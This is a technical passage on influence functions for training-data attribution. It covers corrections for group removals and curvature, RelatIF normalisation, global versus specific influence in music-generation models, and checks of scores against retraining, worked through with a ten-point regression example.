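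For the four common points with label 1 in the original ten-point regression, this sum is too small. The formula predicts that removing each point shifts θ₁ by −0.5/8 = −0.0625, so removing all four should lower the prediction at (1, 1) by 0.25. Retraining lowers it by 0.5, because the remaining common points all have label 0 and θ₁ falls to 0. The formula divides by a curvature of 8, but half of that comes from the four removed points, and dividing by the remaining 4 gives the correct change of 0.5.

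Koh and colleagues derive the same correction for k identical copies in a two-class linear model:

$$\text{effect on prediction} \approx \frac{\text{sum of the } k \text{ estimates}}{1 - k h}$$

Here h is one copy's share of the total curvature, which in a least-squares regression is its leverage. In the example, k = 4 and h = 1/8, so the true effect is twice the sum. If a group supplies 1 per cent of the curvature in its direction, the sum is about 1 per cent too small. If it supplies 90 per cent, the true effect is ten times the sum. The formula is one step of Newton's method using the Hessian of the remaining data, which is exact for a squared-error loss and approximate for others.

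In 2019, Koh and colleagues looked for groups of training examples whose summed scores would not predict the effect of removing them. They trained linear classifiers on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each dataset, each with 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training examples. The examples in some groups shared a feature value, some groups had similar gradients, and some had large scores on the same test example. To their surprise, the rank correlation between the summed scores and the effects of retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99. The sums usually underestimated the size of the effect, often by a lot, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

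The mathematics doesn't guarantee such a good ranking. The correction factor depends on how much similar data remains after the removal, so it can be large for one group and close to 1 for another. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets in which the sums ranked groups poorly or even had the wrong sign.

The estimate for a group can also be wrong when its members have opposing effects. If the test point in the ten-point regression is moved to (2, 1), the model predicts 1.5. For the removal of two common points with label 1 and the rare point with label 0, the formula predicts changes of −0.25 from the common points and +0.25 from the rare one, which sum to zero. Retraining instead gives θ = (1/3, 1) and a prediction of 1.67. The two common points supplied a quarter of the curvature along θ₁, so their true effect is 4/3 of the estimate. The rare point supplied half the curvature along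 θ₂, so its true effect is twice the estimate and outweighs that of the common points.

### Correcting the sum

One recent correction concerns the test loss. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the summed parameter shift but take into account that the test loss is curved:

$$\text{group score} = g_{\text{test}}^{\top} \Delta_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta_S^{\top} H_{\text{test}}\, \Delta_S, \qquad \Delta_S = \sum_{i \in S} H^{-1} g_i$$

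$H_{\text{test}}$ is the second derivative of the test loss, and S is the group. The second term is a sum of contributions, one from each pair of members. If both members of a pair shift the test predictions in the same direction, their contribution is positive, so removing both raises the loss by more than the sum of their scores. Heo and colleagues prove that, for a two-class linear classifier, two similar inputs make a positive contribution if their labels agree and a negative one if their labels differ.

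For the four common points with label 1, retraining raises the loss on the original test point, (1, 1) with label 1.5, from 0.125 to 0.5. The table shows how much of this 0.375 rise each correction captures.

| Hessian used for the parameter shift | Test loss treated as | Predicted rise in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| all ten points | a straight line (sum of scores) | 0.125 |
| all ten points | a curve (Heo and colleagues) | 0.156 |
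| the six remaining points | a straight line | 0.25 |
| the six remaining points | a curve | 0.375 |

In this example, most of the error comes from the parameter shift, which Heo and colleagues leave as a plain sum. The prediction itself is linear in the parameters, so their correction is zero and the estimate stays at −0.25.

Their retraining tests covered six combinations of dataset and model, from linear classifiers to a small image network. They usually formed 50 groups of 400 examples and retrained without each group. Each group contained a random training example and its nearest neighbours in the model's outputs. The plain sums ranked the groups well in some settings, but in others their rank correlation with the measured effects was close to zero. The corrected score had the highest correlation in all six combinations, with gains of up to 0.67.

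The plain sums were much worse here than in 2019. Neural networks are harder cases than linear classifiers, but the choice of target may also matter. Heo and colleagues predicted the average loss on the whole test set, while Koh and colleagues looked at individual test examples. A well-trained model is usually near the minimum of the average test loss, where the slope is small and the curvature accounts for more of the change.

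Heo and colleagues also used the pairwise terms to choose fine-tuning data for a language model with eight billion parameters. Their method picks examples one at a time and lowers the scores of those similar to examples already picked. It selected 5 per cent of the pool that Xia and colleagues used for LESS for each of seven tasks. The resulting models averaged 66.9 across the tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for choosing the examples with the highest individual scores. On school mathematics, choosing by individual score gave 19.4, compared with 46.8 for random selection. A smaller experiment on handwritten digits may explain why. When only a few hundred images were chosen by individual score, most came from a handful of classes.

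Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, correct the parameter shift by splitting the group into clusters of examples with similar gradients and fitting a separate multiplier to each cluster's shift. The multipliers account for the curvature lost when the group is removed. In the example with the test point at (2, 1), the predicted change is zero, and a single multiplier for the whole group would leave it at zero. Separate multipliers of 4/3 for the common points and 2 for the rare one give the correct prediction.

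They also measure how much the individual scores within a group vary, using half their variance. In three models, groups with higher variance tended to have larger errors in their summed scores. High variance can therefore warn, without retraining, that a group's summed score may be inaccurate.

Using two clusters instead of one raised the median R², the share of variation in the effects that the predictions explain, from 0.891 to 0.945 for a linear classifier with 30 per cent of its data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for an image network with 1 per cent removed. But Choi and colleagues compared their predictions with a reference that starts from the finished model and penalises changes to its outputs and parameters. This reference stays closer to what influence functions assume than ordinary retraining does. They also drew the groups at random, so the members are less alike than near-copies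 would be.

Clustering can also reduce computation. *Clustered Influence Functions* (Badó and Fenech, 2026) presents a method that groups the training data by gradient similarity, does the compute-intensive Hessian calculation once per group, and stores the results for later queries about any subset.

### Choosing between one example and a group

The right unit to score is whatever one is considering removing. If a hospital has to delete one patient's record, it should score that record alone, and a score near zero can be correct. Finding out where a model learned a fact, or what a publisher's articles contributed to it, requires scoring all the relevant documents together. Koh and colleagues grouped the examples in a language dataset by the person who wrote them. The rank correlation between each writer's summed score and the effect of retraining without that writer's examples was 0.77 to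 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a person had written did not predict their influence.

It also makes sense to score examples as a group when the two largest influences on a training example are almost equal, or when a list of top examples contains several versions of the same thing. Summed scores are probably good enough for ranking groups that each supply a small part of the curvature. For a group that supplies much of the curvature, using the Hessian of the remaining data gives a better estimate. If the model fits the whole group perfectly, only retraining or a score that covers the training run will reveal an effect.

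The group also has to be complete. In the regression where all eight common points have label 1, removing seven of them does not change the prediction, but removing all eight lowers it by 1. A search for matching text would easily find near-copies that differ by one token, like those in the GPT-Neo experiment, but could miss documents that state the same fact in different words.

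## Separating similarity from unusualness

A training example can score high because it resembles the test example or because removing it would change the whole model. Barshan and colleagues designed relative influence, or RelatIF, to tell these cases apart. They compare training examples by how much each could change the test loss while changing the model as a whole by at most a fixed amount.

The RelatIF paper illustrates the problem with a linear classifier on two-dimensional data. With plain influence, one outlier was the most influential training example for a wide region of possible test points, and five other badly fitted points were the most influential for the rest. With RelatIF, the outlier's region shrank, and 65 other training examples were the most influential outside it.

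### Two limits on the model's change

Suppose that, instead of removing a training example, we change its weight by a small amount ε. In the linear approximation, the parameters move a distance of |ε| times the length of $H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$, and the test loss changes by |ε| times the size of the influence score. θ-RelatIF limits how far the parameters may move:

$$|\varepsilon| \, \lVert H^{-1} g_{\text{train}} \rVert \leq \delta$$

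Here δ is the allowed distance, not a damping constant. The effect on the test loss grows in proportion to |ε|, so it is largest when the parameters have moved the full distance. Solving for |ε| and multiplying by the influence score gives the size of that effect. Since δ is the same for every training example, we can drop it:

$$\theta\text{-RelatIF} = \frac{g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}}{\lVert H^{-1} g_{\text{train}} \rVert}$$

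ℓ-RelatIF limits the change in the model's losses instead. For each training input, take the labels that the model itself would predict, weighted by their probabilities, and average the squared change in loss over them. A label with gradient g has its loss changed by $\varepsilon\, g^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$, up to sign. Squaring this and adding over the training inputs gives

$$\varepsilon^2 \, g_{\text{train}}^{\top} H^{-1} \Big( \sum \mathbb{E}\,[g g^{\top}] \Big) H^{-1} g_{\text{train}} = \varepsilon^2 \, g_{\text{train}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

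The sum in brackets is the Fisher information, which Barshan and colleagues use in place of the Hessian here, so it cancels one of the two inverses. What remains is ε² times the example's self-influence, so the same reasoning as before gives

$$\ell\text{-RelatIF} = \frac{g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}}{\sqrt{g_{\text{train}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}}}$$

This equals the corrected cosine times the length of the corrected test gradient, so for a given test example, it ranks the training examples in the same order as the corrected cosine does.

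Both denominators are positive, so dividing by them doesn't change whether an example counts as helpful or harmful. But the result no longer estimates a change in loss. It also takes more computation, because every training example needs its own denominator. Barshan and colleagues estimated the denominators in advance with approximations related to K-FAC.

### Why only one form closes the gap

In the ten-point regression, the rare point with label 1 has four times the influence score of the common point with label 1. θ-RelatIF gives both points 0.5. ℓ-RelatIF gives the common point 0.177 and the rare one 0.354.

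Removing the common point moves θ₁ by 0.0625, and removing the rare one moves θ₂ by 0.25. θ-RelatIF rescales both moves to the same length, and the test loss is equally steep along both axes, so the scores are equal. Under ℓ-RelatIF, θ₂ may move twice as far as θ₁ for the same sum of squared changes in loss, because θ₂ affects the losses of only two training points while θ₁ affects eight.

The algebra gives the same result. For a gradient along a single eigenvector with curvature λ, both the influence score and the length of the parameter change contain 1/λ, so dividing the score by the length cancels λ. The square root of self-influence contains only 1/√λ, so dividing by it, as ℓ-RelatIF does, leaves a factor of 1/√λ. For curvatures of 8 and 2, the remaining gap is a factor of √(8/2) = 2.

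θ-RelatIF does not cancel curvature for gradients that mix several directions. Keep the Hessian at diag(8, 2) and consider a training gradient identical to the test gradient, (−0.5, −0.5). θ-RelatIF gives it 0.606. A training gradient of (−2, −0.5) gets 0.707, the highest possible value, because dividing by the curvatures turns it into a parameter change exactly in line with the test gradient. θ-RelatIF can therefore rank an example that leans towards steep, common directions above a perfect match. ℓ-RelatIF gives the perfect match its highest possible value, 0.395, and the other gradient 0.316.

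### What happens to a wrong label

A gradient is an error times a sensitivity, so dividing by any measure of the gradient's length cancels the size of the error. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) show this for the corrected cosine in models with a single output, in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. They conclude that the score does not depend on the training label, which would explain why RelatIF selects fewer mislabelled examples. Strictly, the score still depends on the label through the sign of the error, which determines whether the example counts as helpful or harmful.

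In the version of the regression with one wrong label, the wrongly labelled common point has an influence score seven times as large as that of a correctly labelled one, with the opposite sign. Under both forms of RelatIF, the two scores differ only in sign.

A score that ignores labels can still favour rare examples. Tailor and colleagues propose measuring how much removing a training example increases the uncertainty about a test prediction. Under their approximation, this measure depends only on the inputs, yet it favours examples about which the model is uncertain. For the test point (1, 1) in the ten-point regression, with a noise variance of 1 and no prior, the measure is about 21 times as large for a rare point as for a common one.

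Hammoudeh and Lowd proposed a simpler correction in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022). They scale the training and test gradients to length one before computing influence. This is meant to correct what they call the low-loss penalty, which makes examples that a model predicts confidently look uninfluential. Renormalising also works for methods without a Hessian, such as TracIn. Rescaling the test gradient matters in TracIn because checkpoints with low test loss would otherwise count for less.

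The table compares the effect of dividing the influence score by different quantities. The last column comes from the version with one wrong label, and the others from the original regression.

| Influence score divided by | Common, label 1 | Rare, label 1 | Rare relative to common | Wrong label relative to correct, in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.031 | 0.125 | 4 | 7 |
| length of the training gradient | 0.063 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
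| square root of self-influence (ℓ-RelatIF) | 0.177 | 0.354 | 2 | 1 |
| length of the parameter change (θ-RelatIF) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

All three corrections remove the advantage of training examples that the model fits poorly, but they differ in how much they reduce the advantage of rare examples. Damping makes these differences smaller. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) notes that θ-RelatIF with heavy damping ranks training examples much as the plain gradient cosine does.

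### How RelatIF changes the lists

Barshan and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. With plain influence, only 4,869 distinct images filled the 50,000 places, so each appeared on about ten lists on average. The network gave the correct labels of these images a mean probability of 0.511. With RelatIF, the lists drew on 26,430 distinct images with a mean probability of 0.928. (The paper's table differs slightly, with 26,381 images at 0.910 for θ-RelatIF and 26,550 at 0.920 for ℓ-RelatIF.)

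The network classified only 73 per cent of test images correctly, so a random draw of training images would probably have a mean probability below 0.928. RelatIF may therefore favour images the network fits well, rather than only ceasing to favour those it fits badly.

In a classifier that predicts the language of a surname, the highest plain influence scores for the Russian name Vasyukov belonged to Russian names that the model misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai. Under RelatIF, the top names all ended in "kov", like Gasyukov and Haryukov.

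Barshan and colleagues also checked the effects by retraining. They trained a logistic regression on MNIST and picked 100 test images at random. For each test image and each method, they removed the training image ranked most helpful and retrained with the same random seed. The last column of the table gives the square root of the sum of squared changes in loss over all training images.

| Training image chosen by | Mean rise in test loss | Mean change in parameters | Mean change in training losses |
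|---|---|---|---|
| plain influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| θ-RelatIF | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| ℓ-RelatIF | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| nearest neighbour in pixels | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

RelatIF's choices had about 80 per cent of the effect on the test image and about a tenth of the effect on the rest of the model. The nearest neighbour affected the rest of the model even less, so a small global effect is not hard to achieve by itself, but the neighbour's effect on the test image was only about half as large.

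The comparison is less striking for individual test images. Barshan and colleagues divided the rise in test loss by the change in parameters for each test image, and the mean ratio was 0.311 for plain influence, 0.459 for θ-RelatIF and 0.475 for ℓ-RelatIF. θ-RelatIF is meant to maximise this ratio, but it improved on plain influence by only about half, and the standard errors of around 0.2 are larger than the improvement.

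### A test with a known notion of similarity

It is hard to say which photographs a network should treat as similar. Dawid and colleagues avoided this by using a physics problem in which one number captures the relevant similarity. They studied the one-dimensional Fermi-Hubbard model, which describes particles that hop along a row of sites and interact when adjacent. Their row had 12 sites, half of them filled.

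When the interaction is weak, the particles spread evenly, in a phase called a Luttinger liquid. When it is strong, they settle on every other site and form a charge-density wave. The order parameter, the average difference in density between neighbouring sites, is zero in the liquid and grows towards 1 in the wave.

Each training example was the system's ground state at one interaction strength, written as 924 numbers and labelled with its phase. Dawid and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with 1,675 parameters, few enough to compute the Hessian explicitly. If the network relies on the order parameter, it should treat all liquid states as similar, and two wave states as similar when their order parameters are close. The evidence that such networks rely on the order parameter came from the group's earlier work with influence functions, so this measure of similarity is not fully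 independent of the method.

Plain influence and θ-RelatIF differed most clearly for a test state deep in the wave phase. With plain influence, the five most helpful training states were nearer the transition, where states are less typical, as a compromise between being unusual and being similar to the test state. With θ-RelatIF, the top five were much deeper in the wave phase, where the order parameter is closest to that of the test state.

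For a test state near the transition, the two methods gave nearly the same result. The training states most similar to it are also the unrepresentative ones, so the correction changed little.

For a test state deep in the liquid phase, the most helpful training states under plain influence were the liquid states closest to the transition. Under θ-RelatIF, the most helpful states lay deeper in the liquid, and the scores of all liquid states were more equal, as expected for states with the same order parameter. The scores still sloped, which Dawid and colleagues suggest may be because the correction is incomplete or because the order parameter is not quite zero in such a short row. Under both methods, the most harmful states were the wave states just across the transition.

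The result depended on the network. In a smaller network with 720 parameters, plain influence already followed the test state into the wave phase, and RelatIF gave very similar results. Dawid and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger eigenvalues of the 1,675-parameter network's Hessian. Larger eigenvalues would make damping matter less and so give more weight to rarity, although without damping, increasing them all by the same factor would not change a ranking.

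### Outliers and an irrelevant sign

Dawid and colleagues also used plain influence on the 720-parameter network to look for anomalies. Multiplying a quantum state by −1 changes every number in the list but has no measurable physical effect. They built a training set in which nearly all states had a positive sign and a few had a negative one. They then plotted each training state's influence score for a positive-sign test state against interaction strength. The positive-sign training states formed two smooth curves, one for each phase, and the negative-sign states lay visibly off those curves.

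Spotting outliers this way required knowing the interaction strength of every state. The flipped states stood out because their scores differed from those of their neighbours on the plot, so they might not have appeared in a list of the highest scores. Dawid and colleagues add that a network can learn to ignore anomalies completely, in which case their influence would be zero.

They then trained the network on equal numbers of positive-sign and negative-sign states. It classified both kinds accurately, which suggested that it had learned to ignore the sign. But the influence scores for a negative-sign test state split into two groups by sign, most clearly near the transition, and the most influential training states always had the same sign as the test state. Every network they trained behaved this way.

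Rarity can't explain this split, because both signs were equally common. The network had kept a distinction that has no physical meaning. Correcting for unusualness leaves similarity as the model represents it, which may include features a human expert would consider irrelevant.

### Global, group and specific influence

RelatIF divides each influence score by a quantity specific to the training example. One can also measure global influence directly by averaging a training example's scores over many outputs. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for music-generation models in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*. They were concerned that paying musicians in proportion to influence scores would let the same few recordings earn a share of almost everything a model produced.

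They fine-tuned four models, two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic, on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. Each model then generated 480 pieces from prompts in 12 genres. For each piece, they rescaled the 30,000 influence scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then split the rescaled score z of segment i for output t into three parts:

$$z_{it} = \text{global}_i + \text{group}_{i,c(t)} + \text{specific}_{it}$$

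The global part is the segment's average score over all 480 outputs. After subtracting it, Han and colleagues sorted outputs with similar patterns of scores into 12 clusters. The group part is the segment's average remaining score within a cluster, and the specific part is what is left after subtracting that average too.

Suppose a segment scores 4 and 2 on two outputs in one cluster, and 1 and 1 on two outputs in another. The segment's global part is 2. Its group part is 1 for the first cluster and −1 for the second, and its specific parts are 1, −1, 0 and 0. The squared scores sum to 22, of which the global part contributes 16, the group part 4 and the specific part 2. Han and colleagues computed each part's share this way over all segments and outputs. The table gives the global share and then the group share, as percentages.

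| Method | MusicGen, small | MusicGen, large | InspireMusic, base | InspireMusic, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 10.6, 21.2 | 13.1, 15.1 | 36.0, 11.3 | 40.3, 11.8 |
| Cosine | 10.6, 20.9 | 12.8, 14.8 | 35.9, 11.3 | 40.1, 11.9 |
| TracIn | 13.5, 23.9 | 13.9, 21.4 | 45.4, 12.8 | 65.1, 17.3 |
| LoGra (curvature-corrected) | 5.9, 7.3 | 7.0, 7.0 | 13.2, 7.6 | 13.4, 10.1 |
| TRAK | 3.2, 3.8 | 2.3, 3.2 | 4.2, 4.1 | 3.6, 4.8 |
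| Random scores | 0.2, 2 | 0.2, 2 | 0.2, 2 | 0.2, 2 |

A method with a small global share is not necessarily good at explaining single outputs. Random scores are almost 98 per cent specific by this measure, because it counts noise as specific influence.

To check that the parts correspond to real effects, Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 segments that scored highest on one part and fine-tuned the model again. They measured how much less probable this made the original outputs, compared with removing 3,000 random segments. For the global part, they averaged the drop in probability over all outputs. For the group part, they compared the drop in the targeted cluster with the drop in the other clusters, and for the specific part, they compared the targeted prompt's outputs with others in the same cluster.

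Removing the segments that scored highest on each part had an effect in the expected direction in all four models, for both methods tested this way (the dot product and TRAK). For the global part, removal lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.0009 to 0.019, or roughly 0.1 to 1.9 per cent in probability. TRAK's removals had larger effects than the dot product's for every part and model, although the global part made up a far smaller share of TRAK's scores. A part's share of the scores is therefore a poor guide to how much the corresponding segments affect the model.

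The clusters did not correspond to musical style. Two outputs in the same cluster shared a genre between 9 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on model and method, compared with 8 per cent by chance. Yet in the small MusicGen model, removing the segments that TRAK ranked highest for a cluster hurt that cluster more than any other in all 12 cases. Han and colleagues do not know what the clusters represent.

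The specific part also depends on how the outputs are grouped. Grouping them by genre instead replaced about half of the 50 segments with the highest specific scores for the dot product, the cosine and TracIn. Anyone who wanted to pay for specific influence would first have to choose a grouping, and that choice would affect who got paid.

### Gradient length or a shared direction

The usual explanation for globally influential examples, given in Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, is that they have large gradients. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found something similar in text. Without scaling gradients to length one, searches often returned long, irrelevant passages, because these tended to have large gradients. If this explanation is right, cosine similarity should remove most global influence, since it ignores gradient size.

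In the music models, using the cosine instead of the dot product removed almost none of the global share. The share was 10.6 per cent with both measures in the small MusicGen model, and fell only from 40.3 to 40.1 per cent in the larger InspireMusic model.

Han and colleagues attribute this to a direction that the outputs' gradients partly share. They scaled each output's gradient to length one and averaged the results to get a vector d. Its length would be 1 if all the gradients pointed the same way, and about 0.05 for 480 random directions. The measured lengths ranged from 0.19 to 0.29. A training segment whose gradient lies along d will have a positive score on most outputs, even if that gradient is short.

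They then ranked the segments by global score and compared this ranking with rankings by alignment (the cosine with d) and by gradient length. For dot-product and cosine influence scores, the rank correlation with alignment was 0.99 or 1.00. For TRAK, it was between 0.52 and 0.62. The correlation with gradient length was at most 0.18 in absolute value, except for TracIn, where it reached 0.32.

The near-perfect correlations say little, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, because they follow largely from the definitions. With T outputs, the average cosine score of segment i is

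$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \cos(g_i, g_t) = \lVert d \rVert \cos(g_i, d)$$

which is the alignment itself times a constant. They therefore put more weight on the weak correlation with length.

That correlation is not conclusive either. A longer gradient moves a score further from zero, whether the score is positive or negative. If about half the segments align with d and half oppose it, those with long gradients will be at both ends of the ranking, and the correlation with length will be close to zero even if length strongly affects the scores. Correlating length with the absolute value of the global score would be a better test.

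The unchanged global share is stronger evidence, because dividing by gradient length would have changed it if length had mattered much. But this result may hold only for data like these. All the segments last ten seconds and have the same number of tokens, so their gradients probably vary in length much less than those of web pages, or of a set of photographs with some wrong labels. Both explanations can then be right, with gradient length dominating in mixed or noisy data and a shared direction in uniform data.

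The ten-point regression shows how an ordinary example can have global influence. If we add a second test point at (1, −1) with label 0.5, the model's prediction for it is also 0.5 too low. Its gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), and the original test point's is (−0.5, −0.5). The common point with label 1 has a cosine of 0.707 with both gradients. The rare point with label 1 has a cosine of 0.707 with one and −0.707 with the other, so its average is zero. The common point therefore has all the global influence, and rescaling its gradient cannot change that.

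Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeGMatch*, found shared directions in a different setting, choosing worked solutions to train a language model on reasoning. In five pools of mathematical solutions, 50 directions accounted for 87 to 89 per cent of the variation in the gradients around their mean. They ranked the solutions against sample problems from five targets and tested whether they could tell from the ranking which target the samples came from. They identified the target 56 per cent of the time when the ranking used only those 50 directions, and 71 per cent of the time after they removed the mean and the 50 directions.

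Their selection method therefore subtracts the mean gradient and removes the leading directions before comparing gradients, but it still considers gradient length. Models trained on 10,000 solutions chosen this way averaged 60.7 on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.0 for LESS and 55.0 for random selection. The method also filters problems by topic first, so removing shared directions may explain only part of the gain.

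It is not clear what such directions encode. Answer format is one candidate, given what Kim and colleagues found about gradient similarity.

Curvature correction should weaken them too, since directions that many gradients share tend to be steep. This fits the music results, where LoGra and TRAK, which both correct for curvature, had much smaller global shares than the dot product. TRAK's share fell further as Han and colleagues made its correction stronger. Curvature correction thus reduces global influence from a shared direction but increases the global influence of outliers in flat directions. Dividing by gradient length instead limits the influence of outliers and leaves the shared direction in place.

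### When to normalise

Normalising makes sense when the aim is to explain one output. A reader who wants to know why a model classified a surname as Russian learns more from similar surnames than from the ones the model got most wrong. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models acquire grammar, normalises to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. Normalising can, however, create a bias towards short sentences. If the same examples still appear for unrelated outputs after normalising, a shared gradient direction is the likely cause, and subtracting each example's average score will help more than rescaling gradients again.

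Normalising does not necessarily hide a rare example that caused an error. For a test point at (0, 1) in the ten-point regression, the common points score zero and the rare ones rank highest under every version of the score. Normalising can also help explain a single mistake. Bacha and George used the gradient cosine to find the most harmful training images for a photograph of a sheep that a network had misclassified as a dog. The top two were a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a picture of a dog and a sheep together.

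For finding bad data, the score should stay unnormalised, because gradient length is part of the evidence. Normalising would also make self-influence useless, since the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compares the gradient lengths of clean and mislabelled examples after training. The mislabelled ones stood out more in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals during training, so how well this search works depends partly on the network's design.

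## Checking the size of a score against retraining

An influence score is a prediction about retraining, so the direct way to check it is to retrain. This is easy for the ten-point regression because its loss has a single minimum, and every training run ends there. The table compares the formula's estimates with the true effects of removing one point, both on the model's prediction for the test point (1, 1) and on the test loss.

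| Point removed | Change in prediction, estimated | Change in prediction, true | Influence score | Change in loss, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common, label 1 | −0.0625 | −0.0714 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| common, label 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0714 | −0.031 | −0.033 |
| rare, label 1 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| rare, label 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

The estimated changes in the prediction have the right signs and order, but they are too small by an eighth for the common points and by half for the rare ones. Dividing each estimate by 1 minus the point's leverage takes the removed point out of the curvature and corrects the error. The estimate becomes −0.0625 / (1 − 1/8) ≈ −0.0714 for a common point and −0.25 / (1 − 1/2) = −0.5 for a rare one.

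Plain scores therefore understate the effect of atypical examples most. The rare point with label 1 has a score four times as large as the common point's, but its true effect is seven times as large on the prediction and almost ten times as large on the loss. The score of the rare point with label 0 matches the true change in loss exactly, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The prediction moves twice as far as the formula estimates, while the test loss flattens as the prediction approaches the label.

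The correction can also change a ranking. A training point with a score of 0.12 and a leverage of 0.1 ranks above one with a score of 0.10 and a leverage of 0.6, but after the division their scores are 0.13 and 0.25.

### Rescaled scores

*Rescaled Influence Functions* presents the divided score as a replacement for the plain one and tests it on linear classifiers. In a logistic regression with two classes, the leverage of a training example is

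$$h = p\,(1-p)\; x^{\top} H^{-1} x$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to one of the classes. Computing it takes one more product with the inverse Hessian for each example, which added almost nothing to the running time.

The researchers used five datasets, each with 1,600 to 9,600 examples and 512 to 3,294 features: environmental sounds, cats and dogs, cars and trucks, dogs and fish, and spam e-mail. They removed 0.1 to 5 per cent of the training examples, sometimes at random and sometimes as clusters of similar examples, and refitted the classifier. The rescaled estimates, added up over each removed set, were nearly always close to the measured changes in predictions and losses. The plain estimates were usually too small.

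The correction matters more when the number of features is large relative to the number of examples. Leverages add up to at most the number of parameters, so their average is at most d/n for d parameters and n examples. This bound is 0.013 for a sixth dataset, of 40,000 film reviews with 512 features, and 0.80 for the spam dataset. When the researchers shrank the film-review dataset, the plain estimates got worse while the rescaled ones stayed accurate.

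Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, makes the estimates more accurate because it adds curvature that removing an example doesn't change. In the ten-point regression, a penalty that adds 8 to each curvature would lower a rare point's leverage from 1/2 to 1/10, so its estimate would be 10% too small instead of 50%. On the dog and fish images, which have more features than training examples, plain estimates became accurate only under strong regularisation.

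In another experiment, the researchers added a test image of a car or truck to the training set with the wrong label. They then compared the estimated and true effects of removing it on the model's output for that same image. The plain estimates were again too small. Anyone who looks for bad data by estimated effect would therefore underrate the examples that affect the model's output most.

Rescaling corrects each example for its own leverage, but not for the leverage of similar examples removed with it. For the four common points with label 1, the rescaled estimates add up to −0.286, while removing all four changes the prediction by −0.5. The paper's theoretical guarantee requires that different examples contribute curvature in mostly different directions, and near-copies violate this condition.

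Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how quickly the errors shrink as a dataset grows. They compared the plain estimate with the Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the remaining data. For a single removal, the Newton step is the same as the rescaled estimate. Take a logistic regression with n examples and d normally distributed features, from which one removes k random examples, with k and d much smaller than √n. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the typical errors in the parameters are

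$$\text{Newton step: } \frac{kd}{n^2}, \qquad \text{gap between plain and Newton: } \frac{(k + d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}$$

For a single removal, the plain estimate's error is about √d times as large, or ten times with 100 features. The parameters move by roughly √d/n, so the plain estimate's relative error is about d/n, which is the average leverage.

Earlier bounds required the loss to curve strongly everywhere, but the loss in logistic regression flattens out far from the minimum. Rubinstein and Hopkins's bound requires strong curvature only near the Newton step. But these formulas assume normally distributed features. Such data has no real outliers, so the formulas describe typical examples and give little idea of the error for a very atypical one.

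### Early tests on neural networks

A neural network's loss has many minima, and training usually stops before reaching one. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how much this matters for influence scores. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, because a network for it is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They took the test flower with the highest loss, removed influential training flowers one at a time, and trained the finished network for another 7,500 steps after each removal.

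The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a common form of regularisation, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. On ImageNet, even the effects measured by retraining were noisy.

Some of this pattern may have been due to chance. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. But the correlation fell sharply between a small network on MNIST and larger ones, so size may still matter outside Iris.

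Epifano and colleagues also compared two networks that both had a rank correlation of 0.85 between estimated and measured influence. The estimated sizes followed the measured ones in the first network but deviated widely in the second. The second network's test loss also jumped during retraining, which suggests that it had left its original minimum. Scores can therefore be the wrong size even when the rank correlation is high.

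K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested whether influence scores from one model match those from another. They trained small networks on 1,000 images to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and compared the scores from pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. The correlation was 0.96 for the gradient cosine, 0.78 for TracIn and 0.02 for influence functions. The correlation for the leave-one-out effect, measured by retraining, was 0.04.

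Leave-one-out retraining gives different results from run to run, so an influence method can't be expected to match it. K and Søgaard concluded that it is a poor way to judge influence scores, and proposed averaging scores over several trained models. In their comparison, the most stable methods were the worst at finding deliberately corrupted training examples, so stability isn't a sign of accuracy.

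Self-influence seems to vary less. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) reports that rankings by self-influence stayed considerably more stable when the starting parameters, data order and batch size changed together. This is plausible because an odd or mislabelled text is likely to be odd for any model. But the experiments used different models and a different Hessian approximation, which may explain part of the difference.

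### What the formula approximates in a network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between influence scores and retraining into five parts:

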